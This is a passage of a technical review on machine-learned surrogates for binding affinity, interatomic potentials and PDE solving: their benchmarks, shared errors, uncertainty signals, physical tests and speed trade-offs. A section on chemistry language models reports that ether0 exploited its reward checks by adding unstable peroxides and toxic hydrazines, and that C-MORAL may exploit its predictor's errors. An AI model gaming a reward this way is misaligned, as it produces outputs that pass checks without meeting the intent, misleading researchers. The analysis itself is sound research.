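Passaro and colleagues' main comparison with FEP used measurements for four proteins. The correlation between predicted and measured strength, r, averaged 0.66 (1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship). They report that this approaches the accuracy of FEP at more than 1,000 times the speed. They removed proteins from the training data if their sequences were at least 90% identical to a test protein's. But all four test proteins are kinases, a heavily studied family, so the training data could still include many of their relatives.

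Boltz-2 did worse on eight sets of measurements from projects at the drug company Recursion. It exceeded 0.55 on three and had limited success on the other five. Passaro and colleagues note that FEP's accuracy also varies a lot between proteins and is poor for some kinds unless experts prepare the calculation by hand.

In the largest independent test, Wan and colleagues compared Boltz-2 with ESMACS, which simulates a molecule in its protein many times and averages the energies, but treats water more crudely than FEP does. On 38,482 compounds for two proteins, Boltz-2's correlation with ESMACS was 0.24 for 3CLPro, a coronavirus enzyme, and 0.45 for TNKS2, a cancer target. The two methods showed no correlation among the 100 compounds that Boltz-2 ranked highest for each protein. Wan and colleagues conclude that drug discovery still needs physics-based methods to check and refine AI results.

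But in their comparison with laboratory measurements, Boltz-2 did better than ESMACS. For TNKS2, which has over 1,000 measured compounds in a public database, Boltz-2's correlation with experiment was 0.77 and that of ESMACS was 0.23. A predictor that matched experiment perfectly would correlate with ESMACS at only 0.23 on those compounds, so disagreement with ESMACS is weak evidence that Boltz-2 is wrong. The 0.77 is also hard to interpret, because it may partly reflect memorization: Boltz-2's training data included the compounds that entered the database before June 2023.

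Boltz-2's predictions for the top 100 compounds all lay within 1 kcal/mol of one another, while two runs on the same compound could differ by about 1.5 kcal/mol. It therefore can't reliably rank candidates that close together, whatever reference it is compared with.

Boltz-2 took about 75 seconds per compound on one graphics processor. The more precise version of ESMACS ran 25 simulations per compound, each on its own processor, all finishing in under two hours. ESMACS therefore used about 2,000 times as much processor time, though the chips were different.

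*ToolMol* found that Boltz-2 accounted for 42% of the variation in the free-energy results for c-MET, compared with docking's 9%, and adopted it as an oracle. But c-MET is another well-studied kinase, and the compounds were already known. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reviews tests on a wider range of targets:

| Test | Boltz-2 | Physics-based method or docking |
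|---|---|---|
| Finding binders in a very large screening set (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | about 0.75 | about 0.58 to 0.65 for docking |
| Scoring binding for ten diverse proteins | barely better than docking | commercial docking programs, in less time |
| Molecular glues, six proteins | zero or negative correlation for four | an FEP method did better |

Molecular glues are small molecules that make two proteins stick together. Boltz-2's training data included only measurements on single proteins, so glues are an out-of-distribution test, and the physics calculation was clearly the better check for them. Such comparisons matter most for the dispute, but one class of molecules isn't enough to establish how the two methods compare on new targets in general.

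A more basic concern is that some of a predictor's accuracy may not depend on the protein. *STORM* (2026) introduces an affinity model that uses no three-dimensional structures. Its correlation within each experiment was 0.58 on a common FEP benchmark covering 39 proteins, but 0.35 on newer measurements covering 278. One component that received no information about the protein reached 0.51 on the FEP benchmark when its developers averaged 15 trained copies. It reached 0.26 on the newer measurements.

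A model that is given no information about the protein must be using general patterns among molecules, perhaps that larger, oilier ones tend to bind better. Those patterns are real and help rank similar compounds in an ordinary project. They would fail on a claim that depends on the protein, such as that a molecule blocks one enzyme but not a closely related one. A correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a network has learned how molecules fit into protein pockets.

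### When the molecule should no longer fit

Changing the binding pocket is a more direct test. In 2025, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tried this on AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks that predict the joint structure of a protein and a small molecule. In one example, they altered the pocket where the enzyme CDK2 binds ATP, the cell's fuel molecule. They replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another version they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The networks still tended to put ATP in its original position, even where it had lost those contacts or would collide with the new side chains.

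These networks look robust only because their predictions don't change when the input does, like the PDE surrogate that returned 10 for every input. The likely cause is that the training data contains many proteins similar to CDK2 with ATP or a related molecule in the same place, so the networks can reproduce the memorized arrangement from the overall sequence.

One limit of the test is that nobody knows exactly what the right structure would be, since a protein with that many mutations might not fold properly. These networks also always place the molecule somewhere, because they were trained on structures that contained it, so a predicted position doesn't mean that the molecule binds.

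Boltz-2 predicts the probability that a molecule binds and how strongly it binds. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* cites an evaluation in which the model's affinity predictions barely changed when the binding site was mutated or the molecule was moved within it. The review takes this as a sign that Boltz-2 interpolates between known examples and doesn't model the physics. If so, its success at finding binders in the same evaluation is harder to explain, and the evaluators found the combination puzzling.

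This is a serious problem when checking claims about drug resistance, because viruses and tumours often become resistant through a mutation in the pocket that weakens the drug's binding. An oracle that doesn't respond to such mutations would wrongly support a claim that the drug still works. FEP can calculate a mutation's effect directly, by gradually changing one amino acid into another in simulations with and without the drug, but it still needs a correct structure and enough sampling.

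### Exact rules and learned rewards in chemistry models

Developers now use property predictors to train language models as well as to check their answers. The best-documented case is ether0, a language model that reasons about chemistry problems and answers with a molecule or reaction. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, trained it by reinforcement learning on about 640,000 problems, with three kinds of check:

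| Kind of check | Tasks | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Program or match with a known answer | Naming molecules, matching a formula, predicting a reaction's product | Just over two thirds |
| Learned model | Changing a molecule's solubility, planning a synthesis step | About 29% |
| Multiple choice, with the answer from a laboratory | Toxicity, scent, acidity, receptor binding, crossing from blood to brain | About 2.5% |

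Narayanan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for properties where "no accurate oracle exists". This keeps a predictor's errors out of the reward, but the reward works only for molecules that somebody has already measured, so it can't score a new design.

For solubility problems, ether0 had to propose a modified molecule, and a network called KDESol predicted whether its solubility had changed enough. For synthesis problems, ether0 proposed starting materials, and a program checked that they were for sale. A network called Molecular Transformer then predicted what they would produce, and ether0 earned the reward if the prediction matched the target molecule. In a separate test on reactions with known products, the published Molecular Transformer predicted the right product 64.1% of the time, while ether0 reached 70%. Molecular Transformer may be more accurate on the synthesis problems,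 which came from reliable, well-known reaction types. But ether0 could propose other reactions, and a wrong prediction could reward a synthesis that fails or reject one that works.

Exact rules could be exploited too. When asked for a molecule with a given formula, ether0 could add peroxides, in which two oxygen atoms bond to each other, to get the oxygen count right. To raise solubility, it could add hydrazines, which contain two linked nitrogen atoms. Many peroxides are unstable and many hydrazines are toxic. The formula check counted the oxygen atoms correctly, and KDESol's solubility predictions may have been correct, so these exploits could come entirely from what the reward left out. The team then rejected any molecule with a ring or small group of atoms that didn't appear in a large collection of real compounds. This makes implausible answers much rarer, but it also rejects some good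 molecules with new chemistry.

*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) relies more on learned predictors. It trains a language model to improve some properties of a drug candidate while preserving others. The program RDKit uses fixed formulas to compute two of the scores, drug-likeness and a measure of oiliness adjusted for how hard the molecule is to make. Everyone who runs these formulas gets the same number, but they only estimate what a chemist wants to know. ADMET-AI, a set of neural networks trained on laboratory data, predicts the other scores, such as the risks of cancer, genetic mutations and disturbed heart rhythm.

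Training raised the success rate on familiar combinations of properties from 33.7% to 48.9%, but ADMET-AI provided both the training rewards and the final evaluation. The result shows that the language model learned to score well on ADMET-AI. It is weak evidence that the molecules are safer, because any error in ADMET-AI's predictions that the model exploited would count as a success.

*On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) compares ways to steer a molecule generator and treats a fast affinity network, FlashAffinity, as "ground truth in place of an expensive assay". This is reasonable because the paper aims to find out which optimizer raises a given score fastest. The paper also repeats selected comparisons with Boltz-2, which it describes as more accurate but needing about 100 times as much compute. If the same optimizer wins with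 both, the conclusion about optimizers is stronger, but a claim that any resulting molecule binds its protein would still need a separate check.

### Rescoring with a second predictor

Researchers can check whether a generator has exploited its reward by rescoring its molecules with a predictor that was not used in training. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues made this a standard experiment in 2019. They split a set of laboratory results in two, trained a predictor on one half, and used generators to search for molecules that it scored highly. They then rescored those molecules with two control predictors, one trained on the same half with a different random seed and the other trained on the other half. As the search went on, the first predictor's scores rose well above those of the controls.

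What a control can reveal depends on which errors it shares with the reward. Suppose a molecule's true score is 6.0, but the reward predictor gives it 9.0. Of the error, 1.0 comes from quirks of that particular model, 1.5 from gaps and mistakes in its training data, and 0.5 from a bias common to all published measurements. If the controls add no errors of their own, they return:

| Second check | Score | Error revealed |
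|---|---|---|
| Another model trained on the same data | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Another model trained on different data | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| A new measurement without the bias | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Selection alone would produce some gap between the reward and control scores, so a gap doesn't prove that the generator found something strange. In 2022, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto argued that the predictors, not the generators, were at fault in such experiments. With more suitable predictors, the generated molecules scored well on both the reward and the control.

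Recent robustness tests often use only the weaker control, which is to rescore candidates with other predictors trained on the same data. In *Graph Forward Distribution Matching for Molecular Inverse Design*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called GraphFDM to produce polymers with chosen gas permeabilities. The reward came from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They then rescored the polymers from nine methods with two other kinds of predictor trained on the forest's data. GraphFDM ranked first each time, so its lead doesn't depend on errors specific to the forest. But if the training data misrepresents some kind of polymer, all three predictors could be wrong about it in the same way.

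They also chose the random forest because it had the smallest error on its own training data. Random forests usually fit their training data closely, so a small training error is weak evidence of accuracy on new polymers. The data is also scarce. A related paper, *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), lists 443 polymers for the same three gases. Holding back half of so few for a control would probably make both predictors worse, which may be why researchers avoid it.

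Predictors trained on different data can disagree about the same compounds. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), which tests drug-discovery agents, compared Boltz-2 with a predictor that uses only the molecule's structure and had a different training set, on compounds held out from real projects. The two agreed for only one of four proteins, MMP8, the only one whose project compounds had close relatives in the public database of protein structures. For two of the other proteins their predictions didn't agree, and for the third they disagreed about the strongest and weakest binders. At least one predictor must be wrong in many of these cases, but the comparison can't show which.

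A physics calculation is a stronger control because it isn't trained on binding data, so errors in a learned model's affinity data can't explain agreement between the two. Passaro and colleagues used Boltz-2 to train a molecule generator for the kinase TYK2, then checked ten of its designs with absolute FEP. FEP predicted that all ten designs would bind and that ten random compounds from a commercial library would not.

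TYK2 was a favourable choice because both methods were already known to match its measurements well (0.83 for Boltz-2 and 0.95 for FEP). The team ran each free-energy calculation only once and reported no laboratory tests of the designs. The FEP procedure also relies on predicted rather than experimental structures of the complexes, so if Boltz-2 placed a molecule wrongly in the pocket, both methods' results could be wrong.

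## Whether a surrogate's errors can be noticed without the simulator

If a surrogate gave a reliable warning whenever it was wrong, most objections to it would no longer apply, because users could run the simulator on the flagged cases and accept the surrogate's output for the rest. Users might get such warnings with little computation by comparing several models, estimating a model's error from its past errors, or testing its output against physical laws. The usefulness of these signals for a checking oracle depends mostly on how many serious errors remain among the cases they don't flag.

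### Disagreement among models

The most common signal of a surrogate's error is the spread of several models' predictions for the same input. It works when the models make different mistakes, but it misses an error they all share, because that error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another. If four potentials all put a crystal's energy about 60 meV per atom too low, give or take 5, their spread is only about 5 meV per atom.

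Suppose each model's errors average zero and have standard deviation s, and the errors of any two models have correlation c. The typical spread is then

s√(1 − c)

If the models' errors are independent, the spread of their predictions matches the true error. If the errors have a correlation of c = 0.9, the spread is only 32% of the true error. In *Proof-Carrying Materials*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) trained two different networks on the same 8,000 small molecules and found an error correlation of 0.46. At that correlation, the spread would be 73% of the true error.

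Networks trained on the same data can make similar errors where that data has gaps. In *Origins of Universal Machine Learning Force-Field Errors in Multicomponent Materials*, Du, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested eleven potentials on 7,599 structures, each containing at least five elements. The potentials differed in overall accuracy but tended to have their largest errors in the same chemical families. For example, all eleven had larger force errors for compounds with both oxygen and a halogen than for compounds with halogens alone, even when the atoms were about equally crowded.

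Measurements of how well disagreement predicts error vary widely. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained four copies of one network on the same data and tested them on 3.76 million new molecules. The rank correlation between the copies' disagreement and error was only 0.229, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the molecules exactly by error. When they flagged the half of the molecules with the most disagreement, 57.6% of the labels (flagged or unflagged) were right, compared with 50% for random flagging and 90% for a perfect ranking.

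Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, got a much better result by combining eleven existing potentials with different designs. Their signal uses each model's largest departure from the average force on any atom, with more weight on the more accurate models. Its rank correlation with the force error was 0.87 on more than a million structures from the OMat24 collection, and 0.82 to 0.92 on other groups of materials. They suggest trusting a prediction when the signal is below 1 eV per ångström, which usually kept the typical force error of the accepted structures within 0.1 eV per ångström. If each potential is 1,000 times faster than DFT, running all eleven is still about 90 times faster.

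These results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns the energies of molecules and the other forces in materials. The errors in Liu and colleagues' study also spanned about five orders of magnitude, which makes them easier to rank than errors of similar size. A confidence score can also have a high rank correlation with error and still fail badly. The score built into one potential, Orb, also reached 0.87, but structures with the same score had force errors that differed by up to a factor of 100.

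In *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT*, the study of metal defects described earlier, Shuang and colleagues found that the spread in predictions across six eqV2 models roughly tracked their energy errors, while force errors were harder to estimate. The test left out the tungsten clusters and the high-energy magnesium structures, two unusual datasets where a warning of errors would be especially useful.

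### When eight potentials agree and are wrong

Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, counted cases in which models agreed on a wrong answer. They compared machine-learned potentials with AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the potentials had been trained on, and looked for alloys where eight potentials agreed closely but differed from AFLOW's energy by more than 0.3 eV per atom. After correcting for differences in the elements' reference energies, they found 10,861 such cases among 1.42 million structures.

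The Alexandria database contained the same crystal in 3,794 of these cases. It agreed with the potentials in 3,151 and with AFLOW in 643. In those 643 cases, all eight potentials were wrong by a large margin. Of these, 68% contained a heavy, heat-resistant metal from the same part of the periodic table, compared with 28% of the cases where the potentials were right.

Some of the potentials had been trained on part of Alexandria, which could have biased the test in their favour. But when Hart and Pursley repeated it with six older potentials, only one of which had been trained on any of that database, Alexandria still supported the potentials 80% of the time.

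Shared errors this large are rare. If the 7,067 unsettled cases include the same proportion of model errors as the settled ones, the total is about 1,800, or 0.13% of the structures. But the test doesn't count errors below 0.3 eV per atom, and a shared error of 0.03 eV per atom can change whether a structure is judged stable. A search could also select structures with these rare errors disproportionately often.

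The result also supports rechecking a DFT entry when different potentials agree closely with each other and the entry is far from their predictions. Such entries were wrong in five out of six of the cases that could be settled using Alexandria.

### Learning where a model fails

One can also estimate a model's error from how closely an input resembles the training data. Du and colleagues found that errors tended to grow with distance from the training data, but varied a lot among atoms at similar distances. One reason is that the error also depends on the direction of the difference. For the same pairs of elements at equal departures from the usual spacing, force errors were 1.81 to 1.95 times as large for atoms pushed together as for atoms pulled apart.

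Mehdi and colleagues trained a small classifier, PROBE, to predict from a potential's internal description of each atom whether the potential's error is below 1.64 kcal/mol. Predictions expected to meet that threshold are labeled reliable, and the rest unreliable. The labels were correct for 71.6% of the test molecules, and PROBE added less than 1% to the computing time. For the 24% of molecules where PROBE's confidence was at least 90%, the labels were correct 93.2% of the time. In that group, the average error was 0.71 kcal/mol for predictions labeled reliable and 10.22 kcal/mol for those labeled unreliable.

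This is much better than the spread of four models, but at that level of confidence PROBE leaves three quarters of the molecules undecided. It also needs training examples with known DFT answers, so it could miss a kind of failure absent from those examples.

### Calibrated uncertainty and CAGO

Committees of similar models usually underestimate their own errors. Calibration corrects this by comparing the spread with known errors and fitting a formula that converts one into the other. Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, use

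predicted error = a × (spread)ᵇ

They choose a and b so that the actual errors, divided by the predicted ones, follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If a = 2 and b = 1, for example, a spread of 50 meV per ångström becomes a predicted error of 100.

Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Geometry Optimization (CAGO), then searches for structures with a chosen predicted error. An ordinary adversarial search maximizes the uncertainty, which can push atoms into absurd positions where the calibration no longer holds. CAGO instead moves the atoms to minimize

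Σᵢ (σᵢ − δ)²

where σᵢ is the predicted force error for atom i and δ is the target. The search needs no reference calculations, but the calibration does.

In a test with 20 networks trained on liquid water, CAGO altered 40 structures. The average force error was close to the target with calibration and about twice the target without it. The calibrated errors stayed close for targets up to about 200 meV per ångström, but above that the actual errors were larger than predicted. Reliable calibration required about ten networks, but a few were enough for the search itself.

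These results show that a committee can predict the average size of its errors on moderately unfamiliar structures, but not that it can find every error. The formula converts a spread of zero into a predicted error of zero, so it misses any error that all the networks share, and Cezar and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. The test also used another neural potential for water as its reference, which may have been easier for the networks to imitate than DFT.

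CAGO's main purpose is to choose training data. Cezar and colleagues started from a single structure of liquid water and repeatedly added CAGO structures, with forces from an accurate variant of DFT. With one type of network, every model ran stable simulations after about 80 training structures.

The usual methods also estimate a potential's error only against its electronic-structure reference. *Errors that matter* (2026) instead combines several variants of DFT with potentials that have built-in uncertainty estimates, and calibrates the result on experimental data.

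### Putting a solution back into its equation

A neural PDE solver allows a check that doesn't depend on other models. The user substitutes the predicted solution into the equation and calculates the residual, which is the amount by which the two sides fail to match. For a linear equation Au = f, a surrogate's solution v has the residual r = Av − f. Because the exact solution u satisfies Au = f, the error e = v − u satisfies Ae = r, and therefore

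‖e‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ · ‖r‖

The factor ‖A⁻¹‖ is the largest possible ratio of the error's size to the residual's. If this factor is small and known, a small residual guarantees a small error, regardless of what data the network was trained on.

If the problem is unstable, the guarantee is nearly useless. Suppose u changes at a rate of λu and starts at zero, so the correct solution stays at zero. A surrogate also starts at zero but has a constant residual of 0.001. After ten units of time, its error is just under 0.001 if λ = −1, because the system damps disturbances. If λ = 1, the same residual leads to an error of about 22, because the system amplifies them. Many flows also amplify small disturbances, and it is usually impossible to calculate a useful bound for them.

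A large residual can also be a false alarm. An error of 0.001 × sin(100x) is tiny, but its second derivative reaches 10, so it would produce a large residual in an equation that contains a second derivative.

The check must also cover the boundary and starting conditions. Still air satisfies the flow equations exactly, so a network that predicted zero velocity everywhere would have zero residual, even for a car in a wind tunnel. Checking the speed at the inlet would expose the mistake.

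Many surrogates don't output enough to calculate the residual. Sun notes that many neural operators return only the final state, and without the states just before it, a user can't calculate how fast the solution is changing. The *AeroZoo* networks predict averaged velocity and pressure, but not the turbulent fluctuation term that the equations for averaged flow also contain. Sun also warns that a small residual doesn't necessarily mean the output matches the solver's, especially when the solution changes over time.

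### Physical tests for learned potentials

Learned potentials have no comparable residual, because DFT's equations describe electrons and a potential outputs only energies, forces and sometimes stresses. A user can still check properties that every correct energy surface must have. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, turn fourteen such properties into a test suite called PESCERT, which needs no DFT. For example:

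- Rotating a group of atoms must not change its energy.
- The forces must equal the slope of the energy. Otherwise, moving the atoms around a closed loop could create energy from nothing.
- As two bonded atoms move apart, the energy must follow a smooth curve with a single minimum.
- Describing the same crystal with a larger repeating cell must not change the energy per atom.

Each test measures the deviation d from the exact answer and gives a score of exp(−d/d₀), where d₀ is a fixed scale for that test. The overall score is the geometric mean, so one very low score reduces it sharply. The potential UMA-S-1p2 averages 0.74 across the tests but has an overall score of 0.21, mainly because it scored zero on the test that uses different descriptions of the same crystal. Overall scores for 64 potentials ranged from 0.95 to 0.01.

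The suite can detect damage that ordinary error measures miss. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned one potential in three ways on 572 DFT calculations for molybdenum disulfide. The version with the lowest force error had an overall score of 0.04, while the others scored 0.88 and 0.99. In a simulation of a sulfur crystal at 300 kelvin, the low-scoring version heated to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and then broke down. The others finished all 10,000 steps.

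But a potential can pass these tests and still be wrong about a material. The Lennard-Jones potential, a textbook formula that describes most real materials poorly, scores 0.99. Three of the four potentials that mostly failed to find the right structure for the antimony vacancy in Sb₂Se₃ score between 0.91 and 0.95. The standard tests used ten light elements, which don't include antimony. The larger problem is that a potential with a false minimum can still be smooth and conserve energy.

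A low score doesn't rule out good verdicts either. Two eqV2 models score 0.10 and 0.12, partly because they predict forces separately from energy, but a different eqV2 model was the best of twelve at identifying stable alloys in Hart and Pursley's comparison. So although the energy-conservation test is important for long simulations, it gives little information about whether a crystal lies on the hull.

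*From Evaluation to Design* (2026) illustrates why smoothness needs its own test. It constructs two energy curves that match the correct one near the minimum, one of which has a false minimum further out. Average energy and force errors don't reveal the false minimum, but a measure of how smoothly the force changes does. The paper's test stretches bonds in one dimension only, so it can miss flaws that appear when a molecule bends or twists.

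A surrogate's design can prevent some errors. Early versions of the ILMlip potentials had false minima at very short distances. Hänseroth and Dreßler added a standard formula for the repulsion between atomic nuclei, which takes over when atoms come too close, and a limit on the network's response to crowded atoms. Together, these changes increased ordinary test errors by less than 1%.

Simple sanity checks can also catch errors. Hart and Pursley found that MACE-MPA, which has the highest PESCERT score, gave iron in a diamond-like structure an energy 0.94 eV per atom below every realistic form of iron. That false minimum would distort the formation energy of every compound containing iron. They screened for pure elements whose volume changed drastically, whose energy was implausibly low, or whose isolated atoms had less energy than the solid. Removing the bad structures reduced MACE-MPA's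 average formation-energy error from 48 to 33 meV per atom.

### The Proof-Carrying Materials audit

The most dramatic claims about undetected errors come from Basu and Chakraborty's March 2026 audit. They report that CHGNet, used alone to screen 25,000 crystals, missed 93% of those that are stable according to DFT, a recall of 0.07. CHGNet's recall on the same family of crystals is 0.758 in Matbench Discovery. Basu and Chakraborty counted a crystal as stable if it was within 25 meV per atom of the hull, while Matbench Discovery requires it to be on or below the hull. The different cutoffs can't explain the gap, because CHGNet's recall was 0.84 when Hart and Pursley used the 25 meV cutoff on alloys.

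The two protocols also use different structures. Matbench Discovery starts with a plausible crystal and uses the potential to move the atoms to an energy minimum. Much of the audit's testing used cells with the right elements and volume but with atoms at artificial positions based on the golden ratio. These structures are not the crystals named in the claims, and their atoms can be extremely close together.

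Basu and Chakraborty say that the labels behind the recall of 0.07 come from relaxed crystals, but their other figures are hard to reconcile with that. They list CHGNet errors of 3 to 10 eV per atom and forces of up to 108 eV per ångström for materials that are stable according to DFT, although forces in a relaxed crystal are close to zero. CHGNet's average error on Matbench Discovery is 0.063 eV per atom, so at most about 3% of the crystals in that benchmark could have errors of 2 eV per atom or more. CHGNet's recall is also 0.676 in another of the audit's tests, where it accepts any material whose predicted forces stay below 50 eV per ångström. The 0.07 is therefore poor evidence of how well CHGNet identifies stable materials, and probably reflects artificial structures or mismatched energy scales.

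Some of the stability labels also look wrong. The audit lists WSe₂ at −0.558 eV per atom relative to the hull. A value that far below zero would be extraordinary for a well-known compound, and it looks more like a formation energy.

The force test has a more basic flaw. It fails a potential for predicting a force above 50 eV per ångström, but the correct force at these artificial positions is often larger than that. When Basu and Chakraborty ran DFT on 18 of the structures, every one had a force above 50. CHGNet predicted less than 50 for 13 of them, so it would have passed the test on those structures. For one copper–zinc structure, DFT gave 557 and CHGNet gave 36.

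In the force test, 1,335 of CHGNet's 1,553 failures (86%) were also failures for MACE, although the audit also claims that different potentials fail on largely different materials. The main text gives a correlation of 0.10 between the forces that CHGNet and TensorNet predict, while a supplementary figure gives a correlation of 0.69 between their errors.

The correlation of 0.039 between uncertainty and failure comes from a narrow test. Basu and Chakraborty shifted the atoms in 200 materials by about 0.01 ångströms, five times each, and measured how much CHGNet's prediction varied. This tests whether the learned energy surface is steady under tiny movements, but a steady surface can still be wrong. The test didn't involve a committee, a calibrated estimate or a classifier like PROBE, so it doesn't show that uncertainty estimates fail in general.

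On the same 18 structures, DFT's largest force was typically about 12 times CHGNet's, which is clear evidence that CHGNet underestimates forces when atoms are very badly placed. The structures came from materials chosen for their large errors, so the ratio can't be generalized to ordinary crystals.

The audit's advice to send risky materials to DFT is reasonable, but its own simulation suggests that the benefit is modest. In a search for materials that convert heat to electricity, CHGNet alone found 244 of the 488 that the audit labels stable. Adding MACE raised this to 253, and adding 130 DFT calculations on randomly chosen candidates raised it to 296. Choosing those 130 with the audit's risk model gave 306. The headline gain of 62 materials therefore comes mostly from running DFT at all, and only 10 of them come from using the risk model to choose candidates.

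The audit also includes proofs in the proof assistant Lean. The main theorem states that CHGNet's energy error is at most 2 eV per atom and its largest force at most 50 eV per ångström for every material within certain limits, such as a maximum atomic number. But the proof starts from an axiom called `oracle_guarantee` that assumes exactly this, so Lean's confirmation that the conclusion follows is trivial. Basu and Chakraborty do say that the proofs check the reasoning and not the physics.

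Another proof bounds the total error by adding the potential's error to DFT's. The addition is valid, but the proof assumes that DFT is always within 0.1 eV per atom of the truth. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues described earlier, PBE's average error in formation energy was 0.164 eV per atom. Even if every assumption held, an error bound of 2 eV per atom would be 80 times the audit's stability cutoff, so the certificate couldn't show whether a crystal is stable.

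### What still needs an independent check

Some errors produce no internal warning, and only a calculation or measurement that doesn't share their cause can reveal them.

| Error | Why it can go unnoticed | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Several potentials share a wrong energy | They agree, and the energy surface is smooth | DFT on the same structure |
| A potential settles in a false minimum | The remaining forces are small | DFT from independent starting structures |
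| A neural PDE solver drifts in an unstable flow | The residual stays small | A numerical solver with a finer grid and smaller time steps |
| A potential accurately copies a wrong DFT result | DFT agrees with it | A more accurate method or an experiment |
| Property predictors learn from biased measurements | They share the bias | New measurements by a different method |

Hart and Pursley identified 426 errors in Alexandria, a separate DFT database. In 362 of those cases, AFLOW had found a lower-energy magnetic state that Alexandria's calculation had missed. The potentials had agreed with AFLOW each time, so their disagreement with Alexandria correctly identified the faulty entries, but it took a second DFT calculation to find out why those entries were wrong.

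## When speed is worth the loss of fidelity

Few projects can check every claim with an independent calculation or measurement. The best way to divide the checking between a surrogate and a simulator depends on how long each takes, how many of the claims are true, and how much harm results from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

### How long one check takes

Li and colleagues timed the oracles in their transition-state study against DFT. The median time for a DFT calculation of a molecule's energy and forces was 1.60 seconds. The seven faster oracles handled 38 to 366 structures a second, making them roughly 60 to 590 times as fast. The fastest was GFN2-xTB, which isn't a neural network.

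The setups favoured the faster oracles. The DFT code processed one structure at a time on a graphics processor (GPU), while the learned potentials took batches of eight and the semiempirical codes ran 32 at once on ordinary processor cores. Someone with a single structure to check would probably see a smaller difference in speed.

Checking a single claim can also take many simulator calls. To check whether a proposed transition state belonged to the intended reaction, Li and colleagues refined it with DFT, calculated its vibrations and followed the reaction path in both directions. Their 5,880 attempts took about 4,465 GPU-hours, or about 46 GPU-minutes each.

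Learned potentials save more time over DFT on larger crystals, because the time for one DFT energy calculation rises roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, while a learned potential's time rises roughly in proportion to it. Doubling the number of atoms therefore multiplies DFT's time by about eight and the potential's by about two. Hu and Turlo (2026), in *OptiMat Alloys*, estimate that a 256-atom alloy cell would take at least 3.8 days with VASP, a DFT code, compared with a fraction of a second for a learned potential. They timed a single 90.7-minute iteration and projected the rest, so the figure is rough. For crystals of organic molecules, *FastCSP* (2025) reports that one relaxation step took, on average, about 5,600 times as many CPU core-hours with DFT as it took GPU-hours with the learned potential. A GPU-hour usually costs more than a core-hour, so the saving in money is smaller.

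Learned potentials also differ in speed. In a cell of 10,000 copper atoms, Hänseroth and Dreßler measured 45 microseconds per atom for one force calculation with MACE-OMAT-0 and 0.063 microseconds with their small ILMlip model. A faster potential isn't always much less accurate. In *Overcoming speed-accuracy trade-offs with medium-sized interatomic potentials*, Walsh, Bertin and colleagues (2026) built a potential for a family of alloys. It ran more than ten times as fast as leading potentials with ten times as many parameters, and its errors on new structures were close to theirs.

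The potential with the smallest energy errors is not always the best one for finding stable structures. *Benchmarking universal machine learning interatomic potentials for supported nanoparticles* (Xu, Patra and colleagues, 2026) compared three potentials on copper particles attached to aluminium oxide. For some particle sizes, the one with larger energy errors found more stable arrangements than the other two.

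### Counting the training time

A surrogate's time per call excludes the time needed to build it. For example, calculating the vibrations around a crystal defect takes about 3N DFT calculations for a cell of N atoms. *"One defect, one potential" strategy for accurate machine learning prediction* (2025) trains a new potential for each defect on 40 DFT calculations. In a 300-atom cell, that replaces about 900 calculations with 40. Even with training time included, the potential was more than ten times as fast as DFT in cells of more than 300 atoms. In small cells DFT was faster, because training alone took longer than the whole DFT calculation.

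Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, give a formula for the number of queries after which a surrogate has saved time overall:

break-even queries = (time to generate data + time to train) / (solver time per query − surrogate time per query)

They measured these times for Darcy flow, the seepage problem described earlier, and compared the two methods at equal accuracy. On a 64 × 64 grid, a neural operator took 0.68 milliseconds per query and the numerical solver took 8.9. With 1,000 training solutions, the network's total time, including the up-front work, matched the solver's after about 31,000 queries. The up-front work took about four minutes, in which the solver could answer nearly 30,000 queries.

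A finer grid slowed the network but barely improved its accuracy, so a coarse numerical solution could still match it. On a 512 × 512 grid, the break-even point rose to about 920,000 queries. With 500 or fewer training solutions, the network never broke even, because each query took longer than a numerical solution of similar accuracy. The hardware favoured the network, which ran on a GPU while the solver ran on a single processor core.

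The same review recalculates a well-known speed-up from the paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator. The network took 0.005 seconds per query and the solver took 2.2, a 440-fold difference, but generating the data and training the network took about 12 hours. Including that preparation, the 30,000 queries in the paper's application took about 12 hours with the network and 18 with the solver, so the overall speed-up was a factor of 1.5.

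Training the universal potential that currently leads Matbench Discovery took 3,600 GPU-hours, according to Hänseroth and Dreßler, but someone who downloads a finished potential doesn't have to repeat that work. A shared potential can therefore save its users time from the first query, while a neural PDE solver built for one problem may need tens of thousands of queries before it saves time overall.

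### Speed-ups against weak baselines

Many published speed-ups for neural PDE solvers come from unfair comparisons. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method on a problem related to fluid flow. They judged that 60 of the papers (79%) used a weak baseline.

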